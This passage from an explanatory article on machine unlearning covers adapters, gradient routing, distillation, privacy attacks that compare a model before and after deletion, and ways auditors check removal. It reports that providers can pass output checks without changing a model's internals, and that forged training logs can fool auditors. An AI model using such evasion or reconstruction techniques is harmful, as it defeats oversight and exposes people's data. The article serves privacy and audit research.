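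This kind of overlap is hard to avoid with web text. For FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues removed news and creative writing from the public dataset before training the base, so that the experts' data would be separate. A real publisher's articles may still be in the base's training data as copies and long quotations on other sites. In Abdullah's tests with the Pythia models, the removed records came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Pythia's pretraining data include Wikipedia, so the base had probably already been trained on many of the same articles. The replay exactly removes the effect of the later training on those records, but not what the base learned from them in pretraining.

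External memories have the same problem. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, give an image model a separate memory with one entry for each person in the training set. The developer can delete a person's entry completely, but the image model also trained on that person's pictures, and its features produced the entry. Fan and colleagues therefore train the model a little more after each deletion, which is up to 54.8 times faster than retraining. They claim no formal guarantee of removal.

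### Removing an adapter or adding one

Some unlearning methods add an adapter instead of removing one. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) insert a matrix U after the feedforward part of selected layers. U starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The developer then adjusts it so that text from the forget set produces roughly the opposite of the internal pattern that leads to the original answer, while other text passes through almost unchanged. All the original parameters stay fixed, and the paper notes that removing the adapter restores the original computation.

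In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) use several such adapters for models that handle both images and text. Each adapter makes the model refuse questions about one group of people or things. A second AI model identifies the subject of each question and switches on the matching adapter. If it finds no match or its confidence is low, the question goes to the original model. So if the second model can't identify the subject of a photograph, the original model may still answer the question in full.

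Only S3T uses adapters for the kind of replacement that supports a guarantee, because deleting an S3T adapter leaves a base model that never used the fine-tuning data. The other two methods use an adapter to suppress answers, which is closer to filtering, and deleting it leaves a base model that still contains everything the developer wanted to remove.

A developer can make a suppressing adapter harder to detach by multiplying it into the neighbouring weights before publishing the model. This makes the change an ordinary case of model shifting, without a certified guarantee that the information has been removed.

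### Confining knowledge during training

SISA and FlexOlmo separate the data by building separate networks. A less drastic approach is to train one network, let the sensitive data change only certain parameters, and then delete those parameters. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as gradient routing, which blocks, or masks, the gradients from chosen data everywhere except in a designated region of the network. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced selective gradient masking, which applies the idea to pretraining language models.

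Blocking a record's gradient to some parameters isn't enough for exact removal. Suppose the clinic's model predicts (a + b) × conditions, where Dora's record may change only b and the other patients' records may change only a. Both parameters start at 0. The first training step on Dora's record raises b to 0.24. Training on the other three patients' records then raises a to 0.32, but without Dora's record it would have raised a to 0.36. The results differ because the updates to a depend on the model's prediction errors, which changed when b changed.

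The program can fix this by also leaving b out of the predictions for the other patients. Then a never depends on Dora, and deleting b produces exactly the model that retraining would. In practice, someone has to label all the sensitive data correctly. For a topic such as dangerous biology, some relevant text will almost certainly remain in the general data and train the parameters that the developer keeps.

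Both methods require training from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar separation in a mixture-of-experts model that has already learned the material. Their method, REX, finds the experts that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for general text. It adds copies of these experts and weakens the originals so that they compete less with the copies. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones, although both train the router. REX hides the new experts while the model processes general text. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts.

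Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge remains in the old experts and in parts that this training never changes. They therefore finish by lightly applying RMU, the method that scrambles a model's internal patterns. REX fails the condition for exact replacement because every part it keeps derives from a model that was trained on the hazardous text.

The results are still impressive. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed general knowledge by less than 3. The team then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary data to see whether the biology would return:

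| Method | Biology accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The original model scored 83.2%, and guessing would give about 25%. RMU alone therefore lost most of its effect, while REX kept most of its own.

But the two rows may not describe the same test. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer puts the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards. Any hazardous knowledge that returns can then collect in the experts the developer will delete. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so fine-tuning would have to change the remaining parameters. The result is therefore good evidence that a company can fine-tune its own model without undoing the removal, but much weaker evidence about what an outsider could recover.

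### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In many of the unlearning methods that Lizzo and Heck describe as distillation, the student is the original model itself, so its parameters already carry the forget set's influence when training starts. A developer can instead suppress the information in the original model, then use the resulting model to teach a student that starts from random parameters.

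In the clinic's output-only removal, an extra line of code corrected the predictions, but the file still contained the 3. A new model trained only on the corrected predictions would end at w = 2, and its file would contain no trace of the 3. Distillation can thus remove information that was only hidden before, as long as the teacher's outputs don't reveal it.

The student also copies whatever the teacher reveals. If the corrected predictions corresponded to 2.01, the student would learn 2.01. A language model altered by an uncertified shift may still assign the suppressed answer a noticeable probability, and a student trained on those probabilities can learn the answer. The developer therefore has to find out what the teacher reveals before distilling it, but no current test can show that a language model reveals none of the suppressed information.

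Brief fine-tuning should restore the removed knowledge less easily in a fresh student than in its teacher, because the student has no old parameters that could still hold it. A relearning test that compares the student with a retrained network could check this.

Distillation takes about as many resources as training a new model. Lizzo and Heck describe it as resource-intensive at scale, since it usually needs extra teacher models and outside data. It makes most sense for a developer who was going to train a smaller copy of the model anyway, or who can't retrain because they no longer have the original training data.

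## What can still leak after an exact removal?

Someone who sees a mean of 5 for three records, and later a mean of 3 after one is deleted, can compute the deleted value as 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9. Neither mean alone reveals the 9 to someone who doesn't know the other records. The removal was exact, because retraining on the remaining two records also gives 3. But the guarantee of exactness covers only one released model, not what an observer saved earlier, what else the company stores or what other people's records contain.

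### Comparing the model before and after

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested this kind of comparison on real classifiers. (This is a different Chen from the one who designed WGAN unlearning.) They trained each classifier on 5,000 records, then retrained it from scratch without one of them. Their membership test used only the probabilities that the two versions gave for a record, and had to tell deleted records from records that neither version had trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing:

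| Data and model | AUC, old model only | AUC, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram data, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Census incomes, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Census incomes, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |

In the first two rows, the old model revealed little about its training records, but the deletion exposed the person who requested it. The last two rows show that this doesn't always happen. One record in 5,000 has more influence on a model than one in a million, so larger training sets may leak less.

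An observer with access to the parameters may be able to recover the deleted record itself. The attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the parameters from before and after the removal and some public data similar to the training data, but no training records. For ridge regression on US census incomes, it reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly, although the accuracy of ordinary membership inference on such models was close to chance. It also recovered recognizable pictures from simple image classifiers. The reconstructions were less accurate for logistic regression, where the attack's calculation is only approximate.

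The attack works because deleting a record changes the parameters by the Newton step, H⁻¹Δ. An attacker can get a good estimate of the curvature H from public data and multiply the parameter change by it to approximately recover the gradient Δ, which in a linear model is a multiple of the deleted record's features. The same reasoning applies to a linear layer on top of a frozen network, the setting that many certificates for deep networks cover.

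The noise in Guo and colleagues' certified removal doesn't prevent this, because the original and altered models share the same secret b. In the squared-loss example, the two values are 5 − b/3 and 3 − b/2. Three times the first minus twice the second is 9, whatever b is. Fresh noise for each release wouldn't cancel this way, but the certificate requires only enough noise to hide the error of the shift. That error shrinks as 1/n², while the record's own effect on the parameters shrinks as 1/n, so the noise may be too small to hide the record's effect.

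Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, ran a similar comparison on language models. They fine-tuned two small models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the start of each deleted passage, or the question for TOFU's invented authors, and tried to recover the rest. The table gives the share of passages recovered in full:

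| Data | Model | Retrained model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On synthetic medical notes, the share rose from 14% with the old model to 21% with both, and the retrained model alone gave nothing.

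The retrained models leak very little on their own, so exact removal works as intended. Much of the leak comes from the old model, which a company can't recall once people have downloaded it. The difference between the last two columns is the leakage that the removal added. Wu and colleagues chose the attack's main setting by comparing its output with the true news text, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so the news figures may be somewhat high.

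All these attacks need information about the model from before the deletion, which is easy to get if its parameters were published. If the model is hosted, the attacker must have queried it on the right record before the deletion and saved the probabilities.

### Exposing people who stayed

Deleting one person's record can also expose someone who didn't ask for a deletion. Suppose a service publishes the median of 2, 4 and 9, which is 4, and uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of records is even. When the person with the 9 has their record deleted, the median becomes 2, and they learn the value of someone whose record remains. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median to argue that defining privacy as exact retraining is risky.

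A median reveals somebody's value even without deletions, so a stronger proof uses a constructed task that a program can solve once with strong differential privacy. If the program has to give the retrained answer after every deletion, though, someone who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one by one. The number of records needed grows with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

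That task is artificial, and ordinary models seem to leak much less about the people whose records remain. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the AUC for these records was always below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports a significantly more accurate test for such records, which also uses both versions of the model.

Cohen and colleagues propose instead that the updates should reveal nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal. The mean meets this requirement, because anyone who knows the first mean, 5, and the deleted value, 9, can work out the new mean, 3. The definition deliberately leaves the deleted 9 unprotected. An older definition by Garg and colleagues protects the person who leaves, by requiring that everything other people see look as if that person had never taken part. It is so strict that it rules out publishing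 an exact sum.

### Old copies and stored parts

Old internal files can leak as much as old releases. Suppose the clinic uses Cao and Yang's method and stores only its two sums. After Dora's deletion, the current file contains 18 and 9, but last week's backup still contains 30 and 10. The differences, 12 and 1, reveal her twelve nights and one condition.

Replacement methods are especially prone to leaks because they rely on material saved from training. A DaRE forest keeps lists of training records at its leaves, so Brophy and Lowd's deletion procedure has to remove a record from the leaf list and the training database as well as from the counts. If the procedure missed the list, a later rebuild could put the record back into the tree.

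With sharded training, the old finished network and every version saved after training on a record's slice contain that record's influence, so the developer has to delete them all. In S3T, a switched-off adapter still contains the deleted record's influence until somebody erases the file. Some shifting methods, such as amnesiac unlearning with its stored updates, have the same problem.

Abdullah treats deleting stored text as a separate property from exactness. His replay program can run on a data store that no longer contains the deleted rows, but the training log may keep their identifiers to mark the gaps. If those identifiers were patient numbers, anyone reading the log could still see whose records the clinic had trained on. Some formal definitions do cover such leftovers. Deletion-as-control, which Cohen and colleagues discuss, applies to everything the company stores, so a correct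 model with an uncleaned cache would fail it.

### The same information in other records

Suppose the clinic had entered Dora's stay twice by mistake. Its model would then have w = 42/11, or about 3.82. An exact removal of one copy gives w = 3, and anyone who knows the other three records can still work out her twelve nights from that value.

Finding every copy in a large training set is hard. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers rarely organize training data by person, and that the tools for finding someone's pictures make mistakes. Even with a perfect tool, developers would still have to decide what counts as that person's data. A family photograph also belongs to the other people in it, and someone may appear only in the background of a stranger's picture.

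Copies also weaken an argument a company might use in a copyright dispute. The company could retrain its model without an artist's picture, show that the model still produces something similar, and conclude that the picture wasn't the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because copies and derivative works of the picture may remain in the training data.

Records that are merely similar cause the same problem. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested existing unlearning methods on language models trained on groups of similar texts. After one text was removed, the models still contained more information about the similar ones than they had before fine-tuning, with one exception.

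A model can also infer a deleted fact even when no copy of it remains. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model might generate from what it learned from other numbers. In a more worrying example, a user enters someone's address and demographic details, and the model infers that person's state of health from similar people in its training data.

After an exact removal, a model can still infer facts about a person from other people's data. This may be acceptable if the person objected only to the use of their data without consent. However, California's privacy regulators treat inferred facts as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. To block such inferences, the company would need to filter the model's outputs, and the filter may have to store the information it blocks.

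### Requests made after seeing the model

The guarantee for sharded training, like DaRE's, can fail if people request deletion because of what a published model reveals, since their requests then depend on the random choices made in training. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows this with a simple example.

Every record in the example appears twice, and the developer divides the records at random among three shards. Each shard's model memorizes its records, and the three models vote. The vote is right when a record's two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. Suppose everyone whose record is predicted correctly then asks for deletion. The remaining pairs all have both copies in one shard, so the accuracy on them is zero. Retraining with a new random split would raise it to about two thirds, so the models left after deletion are very different from retrained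 ones.

The paper also tested image classifiers with two and six shards. Networks tend to be overconfident about their own training data, so the researchers could often guess which shard a record was in. When they deleted records from half of the shards, the networks trained on those shards were less accurate than the rest more often than they would have been after a fresh split.

Methods that use no randomness, or that draw their noise after the request, are safe from this problem. The paper counts Guo and colleagues' certified removal among them, but that method draws its noise, b, before training and reuses it, so it doesn't seem to belong there.

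Even full retraining after every request can leak information in another way, because a deleted record may have influenced who else left. Suppose Ben asks for deletion whenever the clinic's model predicts more than five nights for him. With Dora's record, w is 3 and the model predicts six, so he leaves. Dora then leaves too, and retraining on Ana and Chen gives w = 12/5 = 2.4. Had Dora's record never been included, Ben would have stayed and w would be 2. The value 2.4 therefore still reflects her record, even though it comes from exact retraining. Cohen and colleagues trace this observation to *Forget Unlearning* (2022), which proposes a stricter definition to address it.

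Banning such requests would be a poor solution. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a company that processes all its requests in one batch and publishes the final model. That model then reproduces the personal information of a man called Bob, who can no longer do anything about it.

### Defences and their costs

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against the comparison of versions. These are their results for logistic regression on the Instagram data, with a random forest as the attacker's classifier:

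| Defence | AUC | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | – |
| Show only the highest probability | 0.947 | Users see less, for almost no protection |
| Show only the predicted label | 0.546 | Users can't see how confident the model is |
| Soften the probabilities | 0.635 | Works only for some types of model |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 0.519 | Lower accuracy |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.7 | 0.477 | Lower accuracy |

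Showing only labels may protect less than it appears to in the table, because other researchers have largely recovered the hidden probabilities by sampling a model's labels. None of the first three defences helps once the developer publishes the parameters.

Deleting records in groups makes each one harder to single out. When Chen and colleagues removed ten of the 5,000 records together, the AUC for logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists postponed unlearning as an effective defence. But postponing means the company uses people's data for longer after they ask it to stop, and privacy laws limit how long it can wait.

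For language models, the defences tested so far are weak or harm performance. Wu and colleagues added unrelated text to the retraining data, up to ten times as much as they had removed. This more than doubled the computation and reduced the leak only slightly. Adding enough noise during retraining reduced extraction to roughly what was possible from the old model alone, but the new model then did barely better on the retained data than one without fine-tuning.

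Differential privacy can also protect sharded training against requests that people make after seeing the model. The version in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* adds noise when it combines the networks' votes, which hides the random split rather than the data. Every prediction uses up some of a fixed budget, and the developer has to retrain everything when the budget runs out. With a total ε of 0.5, an ε of 0.001 per prediction and a δ of one in a million, the paper's formula allows about 2,260 predictions. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* acknowledges that its theorems rarely give useful guarantees in realistic settings. In its experiments, much less noise was enough to stop the attack, with a modest loss of accuracy.

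Hiding the change between versions also makes a deletion harder to prove. As *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes, an auditor could use the difference in behaviour to confirm that the company deleted a record, but an attacker could use the same difference to learn that the record had been there.

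## Can an outsider check that the removal took place?

Suppose the clinic writes to tell Dora that it has removed her record from its model. The guarantees in the earlier sections hold only if the clinic ran the procedure, and she didn't see whether it did. She, or an auditor acting for her, could look for evidence in the model's answers, its internal state, or a record of how the clinic produced the model.

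### Answers, internal state and records

An outsider who can query the model can test its answers, usually by measuring accuracy on the forget set or by membership inference, which barely beats guessing on many language models. Some schemes prepare the test in advance. *SMS* (2025) plants a signal before training so that a check can detect the owner's data in the model before the removal but not afterwards. This doesn't help an owner who considers the issue only when she requests deletion. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that auditors generally can't compare a model with its retrained counterpart, and proposes a statistical criterion for the outputs instead.

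All these tests rely on answers from the company under suspicion. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider could pass output checks without changing the model's internal representations. The mean success rate was 97.0% for requests to remove a whole class and 97.7% for requests to remove individual records.

An auditor who wants to examine the internal state needs the model file, or a way to run the model and see its activations. A process record covers the data, their order, the random choices and the code. To check the record, an auditor usually needs the training log, a saved early model and the retain set, unless a cryptographic proof replaces them.

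Process records suit replacement best. If the clinic uses 20 shards, the auditor has to establish that Dora's record was in only one of them, that the other 19 networks are the same as before, and that the new network never used her record. Comparing files is enough to show that the 19 networks haven't changed, but the other two points depend on records the clinic kept from before the deletion.

A certified shift needs a process record too. With the parameters, the retain set and the secret noise b, an auditor can compute the residual and confirm that it is within its bound. But the certificate also requires that the clinic drew b at random before training, and the auditor can't tell from the final parameters whether it did.

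For an uncertified shift, even a flawless record would prove only that the developer ran a method that doesn't guarantee removal. The auditor also has to look inside the model, using tests like those run by researchers with full access. These tests can find leftover information but can't prove that none is left.

### Different data, same parameters

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove a removal by showing the final parameters, because different datasets can produce the same ones. Suppose the clinic keeps w = 3 and tells the auditor that it trained on Ana, Ben, Chen and a fourth patient called Eve, who has three conditions and stayed twelve nights. Those records also give w = (18 + 36)/(9 + 9) = 3, so an auditor who sees only w can't tell whether the clinic trained on Dora's record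 or Eve's.

Neural networks probably allow many more such coincidences, because each training step follows the average gradient of a batch of records, and the averages of large batches tend to be similar. If a model counts as unlearned whenever training without Dora could have produced its parameters, a company might meet the standard by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that all existing approximate methods can support only claims about the process the company followed.

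That conclusion is too broad. Exact and certified removal compare the altered model with what retraining on the actual retain set would produce, and retraining on Ana, Ben and Chen never gives 3. The definitions still make sense, but an outsider who can't see the retain set can't apply them. Thudi and colleagues themselves accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, but add that somebody still has to verify that the company ran the certified algorithm.

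### Can a training log settle it?

A log of the whole run is harder to fake than a final value. In proof of learning, the developer saves the parameters at intervals and the batches used between saves, and an auditor repeats the steps. Eve's record would fail this check at the first step of the clinic's log. At w = 0, the gradient is −24 for Dora's record and −72 for Eve's, so with Eve's record the first step would have taken w to 1.08, but the log has 0.6.

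Thudi and colleagues argue that substitution is easier in the logs of neural networks. Hardware rounding makes even an honest repetition differ slightly from the original, so the auditor has to tolerate small errors. A batch without the deleted record may then pass for the one that contained it. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, such substitutions produced errors below 0.0001, and about 0.000001 with batches of 1,000 records. They conclude that an auditor can check only a company's claim that it used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

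Later work has challenged the experiment more than the conclusion. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how large honest errors are, which Thudi and colleagues had not done. They trained four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters and repeated the training steps. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the honest errors were at most about 0.000001. Replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest one, so an informed auditor would reject the log.

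However, a deletion request often concerns only one record in a batch, and the evidence that an outsider could detect a substitution is weaker in that case. The errors ranged from about ten times the honest level to nearly 100,000 times. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in large models, some were no bigger than honest errors. The company would have to make an undetected substitution every time the record appeared, which is much harder over 50 passes through the data than over one.

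The auditor's tolerance for error is also hard to set. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, errors on the auditor's own graphics processor are around 0.00000001, but an honest company's log from a different processor can be off by 100 times as much, so a strict auditor would reject it. Baluta and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, would accept no error and require the original hardware, software and random seeds. Abdullah's replays met that standard, but only because the original run kept the necessary log and a clean early checkpoint.

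*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) raises a theoretical objection. It considers all possible records whose gradient is within ε of the deleted record's, and proves that under mild conditions the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of features in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁸, up to a constant. A randomly drawn record will almost never work as a substitute, so a company would need unusual records, which statistical tests might detect. The result is less reassuring when the training data contain copies or near-copies, since a second copy of Dora's record has the same gradient and looks normal.

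These objections make logs look much more useful than Thudi and colleagues suggested. The objections don't help an auditor who has only the final parameters, because the tests they support all need the log. An audit therefore has to cover the starting parameters, the data, the order of the batches, the random choices and the code. The company should also commit to these before it knows who will ask for deletion, for example by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone edits them. A hash made after the request would show only that nobody had edited the log since the hash was made.

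### Comparing internal representations

Zhou and colleagues propose a check that needs no training log. The auditor runs the original and the altered model on the same records and compares their activations in four ways:

- whether different units become active
- how far the overall pattern has moved
- whether the record still has the same nearest neighbours among reference records
- whether it still lies close to records with the same label

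Any further training changes activations somewhat, so the auditor makes the same comparison for retained records. The auditor then shuffles which records count as forgotten to see how large a difference could arise by chance. The altered model passes if at least two of the four measures exceed what shuffling produces.

Zhou and colleagues tested this check on CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, and the FaceScrub face dataset with ResNet-50. They removed data by full retraining, sharded training and four uncertified shifts, including amnesiac unlearning, SalUn and SSD. The check correctly accepted 98.9% of class removals and 94.9% of removals of individual records. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of the models in which only the outputs had been changed. On CIFAR-10, a check took 4.4 seconds.

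For this check, the auditor needs the forget set, a sample of other people's records, and both models in a setup that exposes their activations. The company can keep the parameters hidden, but the auditor has to trust that the activations are genuine and that the company's customers get the same model.

Zhou and colleagues count the check as correct when it accepts a model after SalUn or SSD, although neither method guarantees that the information is gone. The check therefore detects a change aimed at the forget set, which is weaker than detecting removal. A method like RMU, which scrambles the activations for certain inputs, might well pass while leaving the knowledge recoverable. The check also accepted 84.2% of the class removals and 64.7% of the others when the company had removed only 75% of the requested records.

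A check that looks for a change in the model could also fail an honest company. Removing Ana from the clinic's model at w = 2 leaves the model unchanged, so the check would find nothing. The main tests on individual records removed 10% of the data at a time, so they provide little evidence about removing a single typical patient.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. The company first publishes commitments, which are short codes that tie it to a specific model and dataset while keeping both secret. It then proves that training the committed starting model on the committed data, by the declared algorithm, produces the committed result. Anyone can check the proof, usually in well under a second.

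For a deletion, the company retrains and proves that the new dataset is the old one minus the requested records. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, point out that this doesn't rule out substituted batches if the company chooses the batches itself. They propose that the company instead draw batches with a verifiable random function, which generates random numbers along with a proof that nobody picked them. Near-copies of the deleted record remain a problem, and to detect them the company would have to prove how similar each record's effect is to the deleted one's. This identifies suspicious records but doesn't determine what to do about them.

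The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. According to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, is much faster and has handled networks with tens of millions of parameters. Those networks are still at most a hundredth the size of a small modern language model.

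Proofs are more practical when the company trains only an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the adapter's size, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. This suits replacement methods such as S3T, because the company could prove that the adapters in use were never trained on the deleted record. The proof doesn't cover the base model or anything it learned about Dora.

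Proving a shift can take much less computation than proving retraining, because a shift involves fewer calculations. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that sends a model to people's phones, where each phone adapts it to its owner. The company later wants proof that the phones have removed something. Each phone sets certain parameters to zero and shifts others to compensate, then proves that it followed the formula. For a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, this took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and produced a proof of about 400 megabytes. The proof confirms that the phone did the arithmetic correctly, but the researchers could only test, not prove, that the arithmetic removes the information.

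The proofs that handle the largest models don't cover training. Liang and colleagues prove how well a model scores on text that the auditor chooses after the company has committed to the model. By adding up benchmarks of the separate operations, they estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof stops a company from swapping in a different model for the test, but a model that merely suppresses Dora's record could get the same score as one that never saw it.

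| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole training run | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| One training step | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 15 minutes |
| One step of adapter training | Language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| A prescribed change to the parameters | Vision Transformer | About 2 hours |
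| A score on chosen text | Language model, 13 billion parameters | About 2 minutes |

None of these proofs can show that a company has erased its old copies. A clinic could prove that it retrained its model perfectly and still keep last year's model on another computer.

### What Dora can check today

Dora can ask the model about herself. If it gives details it could hardly have got from anyone else's data, she has good evidence that the removal failed, but if it doesn't, she has learned very little. When a company publishes the model's parameters, she can have an expert run stronger tests, such as relearning. Even if the model passes those, that doesn't prove the removal took place.

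In the clinic's case, she might notice that the prediction for a patient with one condition has dropped from three nights to two. Retraining would cause that drop, but so would a line of code that subtracts a night.

For anything more, Dora needs someone with access. Thudi and colleagues expect that checking a training run would cost too much for an ordinary user and suggest that a regulator could do it for users. A regulator could already replay a well-logged fine-tuning run or verify a proof for an adapter, if the company had prepared for this before training. If Dora's record was in the pretraining data of a large language model, none of the proof systems above could confirm its removal, and in practice she would have to trust the company's claim.
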